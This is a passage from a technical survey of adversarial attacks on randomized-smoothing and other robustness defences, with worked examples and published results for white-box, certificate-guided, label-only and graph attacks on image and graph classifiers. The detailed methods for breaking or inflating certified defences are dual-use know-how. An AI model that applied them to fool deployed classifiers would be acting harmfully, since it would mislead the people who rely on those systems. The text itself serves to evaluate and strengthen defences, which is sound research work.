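A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and the noise level σ, and can backpropagate through any part of the system. The argmax still has a gradient of zero, but that does not make the model robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defences from one machine-learning conference. Seven seemed robust only because attackers could not get a useful gradient. With better gradient estimates, the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

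They describe three ways in which a defence can obscure its gradient: it can contain a step with no useful derivative, depend on random draws, or chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The first two apply to a smoothed classifier, which uses an argmax and random draws. Its certificate doesn't rely on either obstacle, but a weak attack can make the classifier look much more robust than the certificate guarantees.

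Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of a failing attack. For example, a single large step may work better than many small ones, or random guessing may find adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.

### Backward-pass approximation and averaging over noise

Backward-pass approximation handles a missing derivative by running the real system in the forward pass and replacing the non-differentiable step with a smooth substitute in the backward pass. If the step is a filter that barely changes the image, the substitute can be the identity function, which is a form of the straight-through estimator. Athalye and colleagues found that their attacks became much weaker or useless when they used the substitute in both passes.

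For a smoothed classifier, the natural substitute for the argmax is the softmax, which gives the gradient of the soft vote share.

Expectation over transformation deals with the randomness. If a defence applies a random transformation t to the input, the attacker uses

∇E[F(t(x))] = E[∇F(t(x))]

and averages the gradients from several draws of t. With t(x) = x + ε, this is the pathwise estimator, so it requires soft votes.

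An attack can succeed by averaging over only a few noise draws. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents on 60 web-shop pages. With added Gaussian noise, accuracy was 39.6% against an attack that ignored the defence and 12.1% against one that averaged over two noise draws per step. With JPEG compression, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% when the attack used backward-pass approximation to account for the compression. The lower figures count the worst of several perturbations per page, so part of the drop comes from extra attempts.

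The approximation fails when the substitute differs too much from the real step. This happens with diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then remove it with a generative model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that these purifiers change even clean images considerably, whereas simple filters and JPEG compression stay close to the identity.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured the effect of this mismatch on 510 CIFAR-10 images. With one diffusion purifier, accuracy was 86.1% under an attack that approximated the backward pass and 41.8% under one that used exact gradients. With a purifier that takes 1,500 small random steps, the figures were 49.8% and 6.1%. Both attacks averaged over 20 draws, so the difference came from the approximation, not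 the number of samples.

Exact gradients through such long computations normally need too much memory. Du and colleagues store only the intermediate images and recompute each step during the backward pass, which keeps memory use constant and roughly doubles the running time. This also matters for smoothed classifiers because some include a diffusion denoiser in the base classifier.

### The loss of the average and the average of the losses

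An attacker also has to choose what to maximise. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class y. With many noisy copies, there are two ways to apply it:

- **Loss of the average:** −log E[F_y(x+ε)]
- **Average of the losses:** E[−log F_y(x+ε)]

Here F_y is the softmax probability of the correct class. Salman and colleagues maximise the loss of the average in their attack, SmoothAdv. They report that Cohen and colleagues had tried maximising the average of the losses and found it ineffective.

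The best perturbation can differ between the two objectives. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one is A. Perturbation 1 lowers A's probability to 0.4 on every noisy copy. Perturbation 2 leaves it at 0.9 on 70% of the copies and lowers it to 0.001 on the rest.

| | Perturbation 1 | Perturbation 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard vote share of A | 0 | 0.70 |
| Soft vote share of A | 0.40 | 0.63 |
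| Loss of the average | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Average of the losses | 0.92 | 2.15 |

The loss of the average is higher for Perturbation 1, the only one that changes the label. The average of the losses is higher for Perturbation 2, because the logarithm gives a very large loss to the few copies on which the network is confidently wrong. Those copies already don't vote for A, so making them more wrong doesn't change any more votes.

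The gradients have the same problem. For two classes, each copy contributes the gradient of its logit gap times a weight. This weight is 1 − F_y for the average of the losses and, up to a factor common to all copies, F_y(1 − F_y) for the loss of the average.

| Logit gap in favour of A | Probability of A | Weight, loss of the average | Weight, average of the losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
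| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

The loss of the average gives the most weight to copies near the decision boundary, where a small change to the input can change a vote, while the average of the losses gives the most weight to copies that are already misclassified.

### The plug-in gradient

SmoothAdv uses projected gradient descent. It takes a fixed number of steps along the gradient, and whenever the perturbation becomes longer than the allowed length, it shrinks the perturbation back to that length. For each gradient, the program draws m noisy copies and replaces the expectation with their average. The result is called the plug-in gradient:

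−∇log((1/m) Σ F_y(x+ε_i)) = −Σ∇F_y(x+ε_i) / ΣF_y(x+ε_i)

The sums in the numerator and denominator, each divided by m, are unbiased estimates of E[∇F_y] and E[F_y]. Their ratio is biased because the expected value of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the expected values. A batch that happens to have a low average probability produces a very large gradient, which batches with a high average probability don't fully offset.

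Suppose A's probability is 0.9 on half the copies and 0.1 on the other half. The slope of the probability with respect to the logit gap is then 0.09 on every copy, so the true slope of the loss has size 0.09/0.5 = 0.18. The average plug-in estimate depends on m.

| Samples m | Average size of the estimated slope |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.181 |
| Exact | 0.18 |

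With one sample, the plug-in gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average of the losses, which is the wrong objective. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m as the number of samples m grows.

However, this bias does little harm if every step has the same length, because the divisor doesn't change the gradient's direction.

### Tests with 1 to 128 samples

Salman and colleagues attacked Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers using 20 steps and 1 to 128 noisy copies per step. SmoothAdv levelled off at 128 copies, while the score-function version was weak at every sample size they tried.

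They suspected high variance, and we can check whether the predicted cosines are low enough to explain the result. Let ε_max be the largest perturbation allowed. Each of the 20 steps has length ε_max/10, so their lengths add up to 2ε_max before any shrinking. If the boundary is flat and each step uses fresh noise, the attack moves about 2cε_max towards the boundary, up to a limit of ε_max, where c is the cosine between the estimated and true gradients.

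The table assumes a vote share of 0.9 and no baseline for the score-function estimator. For the pathwise estimator, it assumes an average cosine of 0.01 between the gradients at two noisy copies, which is an illustrative value, not a measured one. Progress is the distance moved towards the boundary as a percentage of ε_max.

| Samples per step | Pathwise cosine | Pathwise progress | Score-function cosine | Score-function progress |
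| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 20% | 0.003 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 39% | 0.007 | 1.3% |
| 16 | 0.37 | 75% | 0.013 | 2.7% |
| 64 | 0.63 | 95% | 0.027 | 5% |
| 128 | 0.75 | 97% | 0.038 | 8% |
| 512 | 0.92 | 99% | 0.075 | 15% |

The pathwise attack would gain almost nothing from more than 128 samples, which is consistent with the levelling off. Even with 128 samples, the score-function attack would need a perturbation about 13 times the distance to the boundary. If it reused the same noise at every step, it would make only half as much progress.

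High variance is therefore enough to explain the weak attack. Salman and colleagues applied both estimators to the softmax probability, so a difference between soft and hard votes cannot be the cause. Subtracting the vote share as a baseline would have raised the predicted progress at 128 samples from 8% to 24%.

Salman and colleagues also trained networks on the perturbed images that SmoothAdv produced. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of test images certified at a radius of 0.5 from 43% to 58%, and at 1.0 from 22% to 38%. On ImageNet, the share at 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. Networks trained on attacks against the base classifier had noticeably lower certified accuracy. Using a larger number of noisy copies in the training attack tended to help.

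### The Certification Aware Attack

SmoothAdv looks for the most damaging perturbation of a given size, while *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Its Certification Aware Attack uses the defender's certificates in two stages.

In the first stage, while the label is still correct, the attack estimates the average votes for the top two classes and steps in the direction that closes the gap between them fastest. If the current point has a certified radius r, no step shorter than r can change the label, so the attack moves slightly further, by r(1 + δ). A refined version stores the certified balls around all earlier points and uses a binary search to find the shortest step that leaves all of them. Fixed limits keep each step from becoming too short or too long.

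The second stage begins once the classifier mislabels the image. The wrong label also has a certified radius, so the attack can move almost that far back towards the original image without changing the label. It repeats this step to shrink the perturbation. The printed update has the wrong sign and would move away from the original image. Every later point keeps the first wrong class the attack found, even if another class has a closer boundary.

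Without a minimum step length, the attack may never cross the decision boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat and 0.5 away, the certified radii are exact, δ = 0.05, and the estimated gradient is always off by the same 50 degrees. The first step has length 0.525 but brings the attack only 0.34 closer, leaving 0.16, and the second leaves 0.05. Each step covers about two thirds of the remaining distance, so the attack keeps getting closer without crossing. With a minimum step length it does cross, and the second stage can then shrink the perturbation to about 0.78, which is 56% more than the certified radius.

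Cullen and colleagues compared their Certification Aware Attack with projected gradient descent, which they also ran against the smoothed classifier. Each cell of the table lists the result for the Certification Aware Attack first. The excess is how far the perturbation went beyond the certified radius, as a percentage of that radius.

| Dataset and σ | Success rate | Median perturbation | Excess over certified radius | Seconds per image |
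| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.5 | 90% / 91% | 2.02 / 2.17 | 82% / 96% | 0.34 / 2.04 |
| MNIST, 1.0 | 97% / 99% | 2.23 / 2.62 | 90% / 123% | 1.22 / 2.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 91% / 92% | 0.83 / 0.92 | 56% / 72% | 0.53 / 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 96% / 99% | 1.26 / 1.46 | 56% / 77% | 0.86 / 2.15 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 63% / 82% | 1.14 / 2.05 | 127% / 211% | 4.49 / 51.46 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 52% / 91% | 1.43 / 3.42 | 157% / 188% | 5.21 / 50.49 |

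On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the success rates are close, so the smaller medians are good evidence of an advantage. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the median was 10% smaller and the attack took a quarter of the time.

The ImageNet medians are not comparable in the same way because they cover only successful attacks, so each attack's median excludes the difficult images on which it failed. Projected gradient descent succeeded on 82% of images, compared with 63%, so its median probably includes harder cases. Measuring the excess over the certified radius corrects for some of this difference, but not for images on which only one attack succeeded.

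Cullen and colleagues also report that their attack found the smallest perturbation for 84% of ImageNet images at σ = 0.5. This percentage must leave out some images on which only projected gradient descent succeeded. At least one attack succeeded on 82% or more of the images, and 84% of 82% is 69%, but their attack succeeded on only 63%.

The comparison also doesn't show which stage produces the gain. The shrinking stage would work after any attack that finds a wrong label, including projected gradient descent. A direct test would give both attacks the same shrinking stage and compare the step-size rules.

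To get gradients, Cullen and colleagues assume that the defender has replaced the argmax with Gumbel-softmax. They do this for convenience, so that differences between gradient estimators don't affect the comparison between attacks. They note that the attack also works with softmax outputs or other gradient estimators. The results therefore provide no evidence that Gumbel-softmax is better or worse than the plain softmax or the score-function estimator.

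They recommend that defenders keep certified radii and vote shares secret. This could slow an attacker without access to the model, but anyone with the model and σ can compute both by running the network on noisy copies of the input.

### Radius-guided attacks on segmentation models

A certified radius can also help an attacker decide which predictions to target. An image segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as road or pedestrian, and an attacker with a limited perturbation wants to change as many labels as possible. *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (Qu, Li and Wang, 2023) uses randomized smoothing to compute a certified radius for each pixel, then gives pixels with small radii more weight in the attack's loss because a smaller perturbation should be enough to change their labels.

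The weights can be added to any attack that uses a loss. Adding them to projected gradient descent made the drop in pixel accuracy up to 50% larger. Qu and colleagues also built a version for attackers who see only each pixel's confidence scores. It estimates the gradient from two queries per round, and they prove the estimate is unbiased.

They tested the white-box attack against two defences on street and object photographs. On the Pascal VOC dataset, a perturbation of Euclidean length 10 reduced pixel accuracy from 95% without an attack to 41% for an adversarially trained model and 22% for SegCertify, a smoothing defence. This is consistent with SegCertify's guarantees, because 10 is far outside the usual certified radii. With 100,000 votes, certifying that distance would require a noise level of at least about 2.6, even if the vote were unanimous.

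### Lower and upper bounds on robustness

If an input has a valid certificate with radius R, no attack can change its label within that radius. If an attack finds a perturbation of length L that changes the label, the distance to the nearest label change lies between R and L. For the median CIFAR-10 image in Cullen and colleagues' experiment, L was about one and a half times R. The gap can come from a loose certificate, a poor attack or both, and the attack result alone is not enough to tell which.

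A label change inside the certified ball reveals an error. The confidence bound may have failed, which should happen for at most 0.1% of inputs at the usual setting, or the certificate may be invalid, as Khilji and colleagues showed for AuditVotes.

Attack results also need enough noisy copies per vote to be reliable. A certificate applies to the classifier with exact vote shares, but a deployed system estimates those shares from a finite number of noisy copies. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.5. At a distance of 0.45, the winner's share may be as low as 0.54. A vote over 100 noisy copies would then give the wrong majority 18% of the time. An attacker who repeated the vote up to 20 times and stopped at the first wrong result would appear to succeed 98% of the time, even though the smoothed classifier's label had not changed. With 10,000 copies per vote, a wrong majority would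 almost never occur.

Du and colleagues found a similar problem in published attacks on purifiers. One diffusion purifier had a reported accuracy of 46.9% under an earlier attack called DiffAttack. When Du and colleagues ran that attack on their own images, saved the results and classified each one with 50 fresh draws, accuracy was 61.6%. They warn that counting an attack as successful at the first random misclassification exaggerates the attack's strength.

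Certificates and attacks together can settle some comparisons between models. Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks had higher certified accuracies than Cohen and colleagues' networks had under attack. Apart from sampling error and abstentions, this ranking cannot change, because a tighter certificate would only raise the certified accuracies and a stronger attack would only lower the accuracies under attack.

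The attack and the certificate must also use the same measure of distance. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) limits the attacker's largest change to any one feature, but its certificate limits the Euclidean distance. The paper warns that the certificate does not fully cover this attacker. The difference is large for images. Salman and colleagues calculate that a Euclidean radius of 0.435 on CIFAR-10 covers every perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 2 of the 255 brightness steps. At 8 steps, the limit Du and colleagues used, the radius would have to be 1.74.

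### Large certificates for wrong labels

An attacker can also search outside the certified ball for a point where the wrong label has a large certified radius. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, did this with large but smooth changes to an image that are hard for people to notice. The resulting certificates are valid because the label is constant around the altered image, but they don't guarantee that the label is correct.

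Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, did this with smaller perturbations by changing only the parts of an image that most influenced the network. In one example, the original ImageNet picture had a certified radius of 0.40. A perturbation of length 4 gave the wrong label a radius of 1.23, while Ghiasi and colleagues' method needed a perturbation of length 13.3 to reach 1.14. A radius of 1.23 is the largest that 1,000 votes can certify at σ = 0.5, so at that noise level every vote must have gone to the wrong class.

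Vo and colleagues add up the losses of the separate noisy copies, which is equivalent to the averaging that Salman and colleagues advise against. This suits a targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong class, because the copies that don't yet vote for that class get the most weight, and a large certificate requires nearly all the copies to vote for it. In an untargeted attack, the same loss gives the most weight to copies that are already wrong. The attack can still succeed because the perturbations, with lengths from 2 to 10, are several times the original certified radii in the published examples.

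An attacker can change the label more easily than make the classifier certify a chosen one. In the targeted attacks on a single smoothed network at σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 2 made the classifier abstain on 84% of images. The published success rates for untargeted attacks include abstentions, so they overstate how often the classifier returned a wrong label.

Perturbations outside a small ball also defeat defences without certificates. *TARO* (2026) reports an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes to the image, using gradients averaged over 20 random draws. The attack reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10 to zero.

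## Attacks that see only the predicted label

Many deployed classifiers return only a label. An attacker who sees only labels cannot backpropagate through the classifier, and cannot replace its argmax with a softmax or Gumbel-softmax, because both need the logits. The attacker can train a substitute network on the classifier's labels and relax the substitute's argmax, but the resulting adversarial examples may not fool the original classifier. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites an attack in which only 18% of the targeted examples made on other networks worked on Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service.

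The other option is to estimate a gradient from the labels. The score-function estimator needs nothing more.

### A score built from labels

The attack by Ilyas and colleagues starts from an image of the target class, say a dog, and gradually moves it towards the original picture while keeping the label "dog". Between these moves, the attack has to make the label more secure, but it has no access to the probability of "dog". It therefore makes 50 copies of the image, adds small uniform noise to each, and computes the fraction labelled "dog". This fraction is a hard vote share under noise that the attacker chose.

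To estimate the gradient of this share, the attack shifts the image by 25 opposite pairs of Gaussian noise vectors, measures the share at each of the 50 points and applies the score-function formula. Each estimate takes 2,500 labels.

The attack does not need the inner count, because the formula works on single labels. The tested network had 268,203 input coordinates, so 25 random directions give a typical cosine of at most 0.01 with the true gradient, however precisely the attack measures each share. Using a baseline and a separate noise vector for each of the 2,500 labels would raise the cosine to about 0.08 near an even vote.

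Ilyas and colleagues attacked an ImageNet network, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05. When the network returned only its predicted label, 90% of the targeted attacks succeeded, with a median of 2.7 million queries. The median fell to 49,624 when the network also returned the probability of its top class, and to 11,550 when it returned all the probabilities. At the price Clarifai charged at the time, 2.7 million queries would have cost about $6,500.

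### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, reduced the number of queries by working at the decision boundary, where a small change can flip the label. The attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it closer to the original x*. Each round has three steps:

1. A binary search on the line between the current image and x* finds a point x_t close to the boundary, on the misclassified side.
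2. The attack sends B probes x_t + δu_b, where each u_b is a random vector of length 1, and estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary.
3. It moves x_t in that direction, away from the correct class. The step length starts at ‖x_t − x*‖/√t in round t, and the attack halves it until the new image is misclassified.

If φ is +1 for a misclassified probe and −1 for any other, the estimate in step 2 is

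(1/B) Σ φ(x_t + δu_b) · u_b

This is the score-function estimator without its scale factor. Since φ = 2I − 1, where I is 1 for a misclassified probe and 0 otherwise, the sum equals 2Σ(I − ½)u_b, in which each noise vector is weighted by I minus a baseline of ½. Drawing the vectors from a sphere instead of a Gaussian makes little difference, because Gaussian noise vectors for images have nearly equal lengths.

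The attack's version subtracts the average of φ and divides by B − 1, which is the leave-one-out baseline. This helps because the binary search never lands exactly on the boundary. With the recommended settings, x_t can be up to one standard deviation of the probe noise from the boundary, so up to 84% of the probes may get the same label. At 84%, subtracting the average almost halves the variance.

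Round t of the attack uses 100√t probes. For a flat boundary, the first round's 100 probes give a cosine of 0.14 on CIFAR-10 and only 0.02 on ImageNet. Even the lower cosine is enough to make progress early in an attack. In round 4, for example, the attack uses 200 probes and moves by half the distance to x*. If the current image is 30 times as far from x* as the boundary is, a cosine of 0.03 still lets the next binary search shorten the perturbation by about 22%.

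### Choosing the noise scale

The attacker can choose the noise scale for probing an ordinary classifier, unlike the noise level of a smoothed classifier, because the goal is only to find the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Long probes bias the estimated direction because they reach parts of the boundary that bend away. Short probes avoid this bias, but the classifier gives them all the same label if x_t is too far from the boundary.

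Chen and colleagues bound the bias. Let S be the highest score of any other class minus the score of the correct class, and let L limit how quickly the gradient of S changes. If x_t lies exactly on the boundary, the cosine between the expected estimate and ∇S is at least

1 − (9/8) · (Lδd/‖∇S‖)²

The bias is therefore small if δ is well below ‖∇S‖/(Ld), so S must be smooth and its gradient must not be close to zero. Chen and colleagues set δ to the current distance from x* divided by d. For a CIFAR-10 image at a distance of 1, this changes each pixel value by about 0.000006, while one brightness step is 0.004. An attacker who has to submit ordinary image files would lose nearly all of this change to rounding.

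Such short probes may not be necessary. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) lengthened them by several orders of magnitude, and the final perturbations hardly changed. For CIFAR-10, they settled on probes about 1,700 times as long as the originals. Chen and colleagues found the best cosines at their own recommended length, but an attack can still work with a somewhat worse direction.

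### Query counts from 2019 to 2026

The table gives the median Euclidean size of the perturbations in Chen and colleagues' tests on undefended networks. They mainly compare against the Boundary Attack, which takes random steps along the decision boundary and keeps those that leave the image misclassified.

| Test | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
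| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | Boundary Attack | 36.9 | 32.0 | 2.7 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, chosen class | Boundary Attack | 87.5 | 82.9 | 40.9 |
| | HopSkipJump | 72.0 | 38.8 | 11.0 |

Attacks developed since then fall into two groups, those that use surrogate networks and those that don't. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) also uses this division. Many of these attacks search over directions from x* and use binary search to measure the distance to the boundary along each one. This turns labels into a distance that usually changes gradually with the direction.

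*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum to this kind of search, so that each step also uses the directions of earlier ones. The basic attack is ARS-OPT, and the version with surrogates is PARS-OPT. The next table gives mean perturbations on ImageNet for attacks that aim for any wrong class. These means are not comparable with the medians above.

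| Attack | Extra help | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin Transformer, 2,000 | Swin Transformer, 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HopSkipJump | none | 44.5 | 11.7 | 45.9 | 10.6 |
| Sign-OPT (2020) | none | 48.2 | 8.8 | 53.4 | 9.9 |
| ARS-OPT | none | 46.6 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 7.2 |
| QEBA (2020) | fewer dimensions | 16.5 | 3.7 | 31.1 | 7.0 |
| ARS-OPT-S | fewer dimensions | 25.0 | 3.9 | 23.0 | 4.0 |
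| PARS-OPT | two surrogates | 9.9 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.2 |

Momentum helped against the Swin Transformer but not against Inception-v4, where the older Sign-OPT did slightly better than ARS-OPT. Sampling from fewer dimensions made a larger difference. QEBA is essentially HopSkipJump with probes from a smaller space, and it cut the perturbation on Inception-v4 by more than two thirds. ARS-OPT-S draws its random directions from a space with 9,408 dimensions instead of 268,203. If the useful direction lies mostly within that space, about 1/28 as many probes give an equally accurate estimate.

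Attacks that aim for a chosen class are still much harder. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, without estimating a gradient. It chooses the sign of each change using a rotated, cropped or recoloured image of the target class, and tests each set of signs with one query. Once a set works, the attack flips blocks of signs to shorten the distance to the decision boundary.

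Within 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 81% of CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 0.03, compared with 52% for HopSkipJump. On ImageNet the rates were 40% and 36%, and GuidedRay reached 77% when it had 30 images of the target class instead of one. However, the ImageNet limit was 0.2, or 51 brightness steps, four times the limit Ilyas and colleagues used. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of images, and none of the four other attacks tested exceeded 1.3%.

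### When every label is a majority vote

A smoothed classifier returns the majority label of n noisy copies of an input, so an input near the boundary can get different labels when queried repeatedly. This inconsistency first affects the binary search, where one wrong label can make the search discard the half of the line that contains the boundary. On handwritten digits, the recommended search takes about 15 labels. If 5% of labels are wrong, more than half of the searches include at least one wrong label. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that at this error rate, HopSkipJump's median perturbation nearly quadrupled.

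PopSkipJump assumes that the probability of the correct label follows an S-shaped curve along the line. It keeps a range of plausible curves, queries the label at the most informative point and updates the range. The search stops when another query would save less than one probe later. The attack then uses enough probes to match the cosine that HopSkipJump would reach without noise. Its median perturbation did not change when 5% or 10% of labels were wrong.

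Longer probes are also much more useful here. Suppose the probe noise has standard deviation β per coordinate and the defence returns the label of just one noisy copy. The probe noise adds to the defence's own noise, so the attacker gets an unbiased estimate, up to scale, of the vote share's gradient at noise level √(σ² + β²) instead of σ. Raising β strengthens the signal but moves the estimate further from the gradient at the defence's actual noise level.

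A majority vote over n copies acts roughly like a single label with noise of standard deviation σ√(π/(2n)). For a flat boundary, the attacker then needs about 1 + πσ²/(2nβ²) times as many probes as against a noiseless classifier.

| Probe noise β | 100 copies per label | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| σ | 1.02 | 1.002 | 1.0002 |
| σ/10 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| σ/100 | 158 | 17 | 2.6 |
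| σ/1,000 | 16,000 | 1,600 | 158 |

A CIFAR-10 attack at a distance of 1 with HopSkipJump's recommended probes would have β = σ/85,000 for σ = 0.5. The factor would exceed a million even with 10,000 copies per label.

In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) ran HopSkipJump and two other label-only attacks against smoothed ImageNet classifiers, with up to 2,000 queries per image. The average perturbations were at least 30 times the certified radii, and the attacks did worse when the defence used fewer noisy copies of each image. They conclude that a defender needs only a few copies and a little noise.

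The table suggests another explanation. Fewer copies make the labels more random, and none of the three attacks was designed for random labels. The extra robustness could disappear against an attack that was, such as PopSkipJump, which Maho and colleagues did not test. They also report that HopSkipJump sometimes crashed because all its probes returned the same label. When it succeeded, the white-box attack by Cullen and colleagues needed a perturbation only about 2.3 times the certified radius on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, although they used different networks and more noise.

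Chen and colleagues used HopSkipJump to attack a defence on handwritten digits that takes a majority vote over points sampled from a cube around the input. They had to make the binary search much coarser, which would also lengthen the probes under their formula. After 2,000 queries, the attack had found a wrongly labelled point within a Euclidean distance of 3 from the original for 93% of images. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it matched a white-box attack designed for this kind of defence.

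When labels are random, an attack also needs a definition of success. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) requires the altered input to fool the model in most runs. Maho and colleagues let the attacker require a higher rate, such as 80%. With 100 copies per label, reaching 80% means moving the input only about 0.1σ past a flat boundary, which fits their finding that requiring a higher rate made little difference.

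A smoothed classifier can also abstain. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) applies the usual abstention rule to a classifier that adds noise to the network's weights as well as the input. With 1,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, a smoothed classifier abstains at least half the time on inputs within about 0.12σ of a flat boundary.

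Chen and colleagues warn that an extra "unknown" label could defeat attacks that work near the boundary. But an attacker can treat an abstention as "not the correct class" and follow the near edge of the abstaining region, where the correct class has about 55% of the vote. To get a wrong label, the attacker must then cross the abstaining region, which is about 0.25σ wide.

If a classifier uses 1,000 copies per label, an attack with 10,000 queries makes the defender run the base classifier 10 million times. If the system computed a full certificate for every query, at the 110 seconds each that Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet, the attack would take about 13 days.

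### Evolutionary search on graphs

Some inputs can't be changed by small amounts. In a citation network, for example, a link between two papers either exists or does not. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi et al., 2025) uses a genetic algorithm instead of a gradient to attack models that classify the nodes of such graphs. Each candidate is a list of links to add or remove. The algorithm runs the classifier on every altered graph, keeps the candidates that lower accuracy most, combines parts of their lists and makes random changes. It directs these changes at nodes that the classifier still labels correctly.

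On CoraML, a network of machine-learning papers, EvA reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while PRBCD, a gradient attack that treats each link as a number between 0 and 1, reduced it to 66.5%. Each attack could change a number of links equal to 5% of the attacked nodes' links.

Most of EvA's strength came from optimising accuracy directly. In a basic version of the algorithm, ranking candidates by accuracy instead of a smooth loss lowered the classifier's accuracy from 78.9% to 54.0%. Ranking by accuracy fails when the target is a single node, because the node's accuracy is either 0 or 1 and most candidates score equally badly, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues went back to a smooth loss for that case. EvA did better than PRBCD when the attack could change two or more links, but worse when it could change only one.

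EvA can also attack certificates. A smoothed graph classifier adds and removes links at random many times and takes a vote over the resulting predictions. Its certificate for a node guarantees that the vote will stay the same if no more than a certain number of links are changed. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used EvA to minimise the fraction of nodes with a certificate. A gradient attack would need smooth substitutes for the votes and the certification threshold, while EvA only has to compute the fraction.

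Changing 5% of the links reduced the share of nodes that were both certified and correctly classified to below the accuracy of a network that ignores links. The smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so checking accuracy on labeled nodes would not reveal the attack. The remaining certificates are still valid, but they apply to the altered graph.

This attack requires the votes of the noisy copies, not only the final label. Estimating the votes from scratch for each candidate would multiply the computation by the number of copies, so EvA reuses the random draws from the original graph and redraws only the altered links. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that even the ordinary attack runs the classifier many times, which can be unrealistic when an attacker has to pay for each query.
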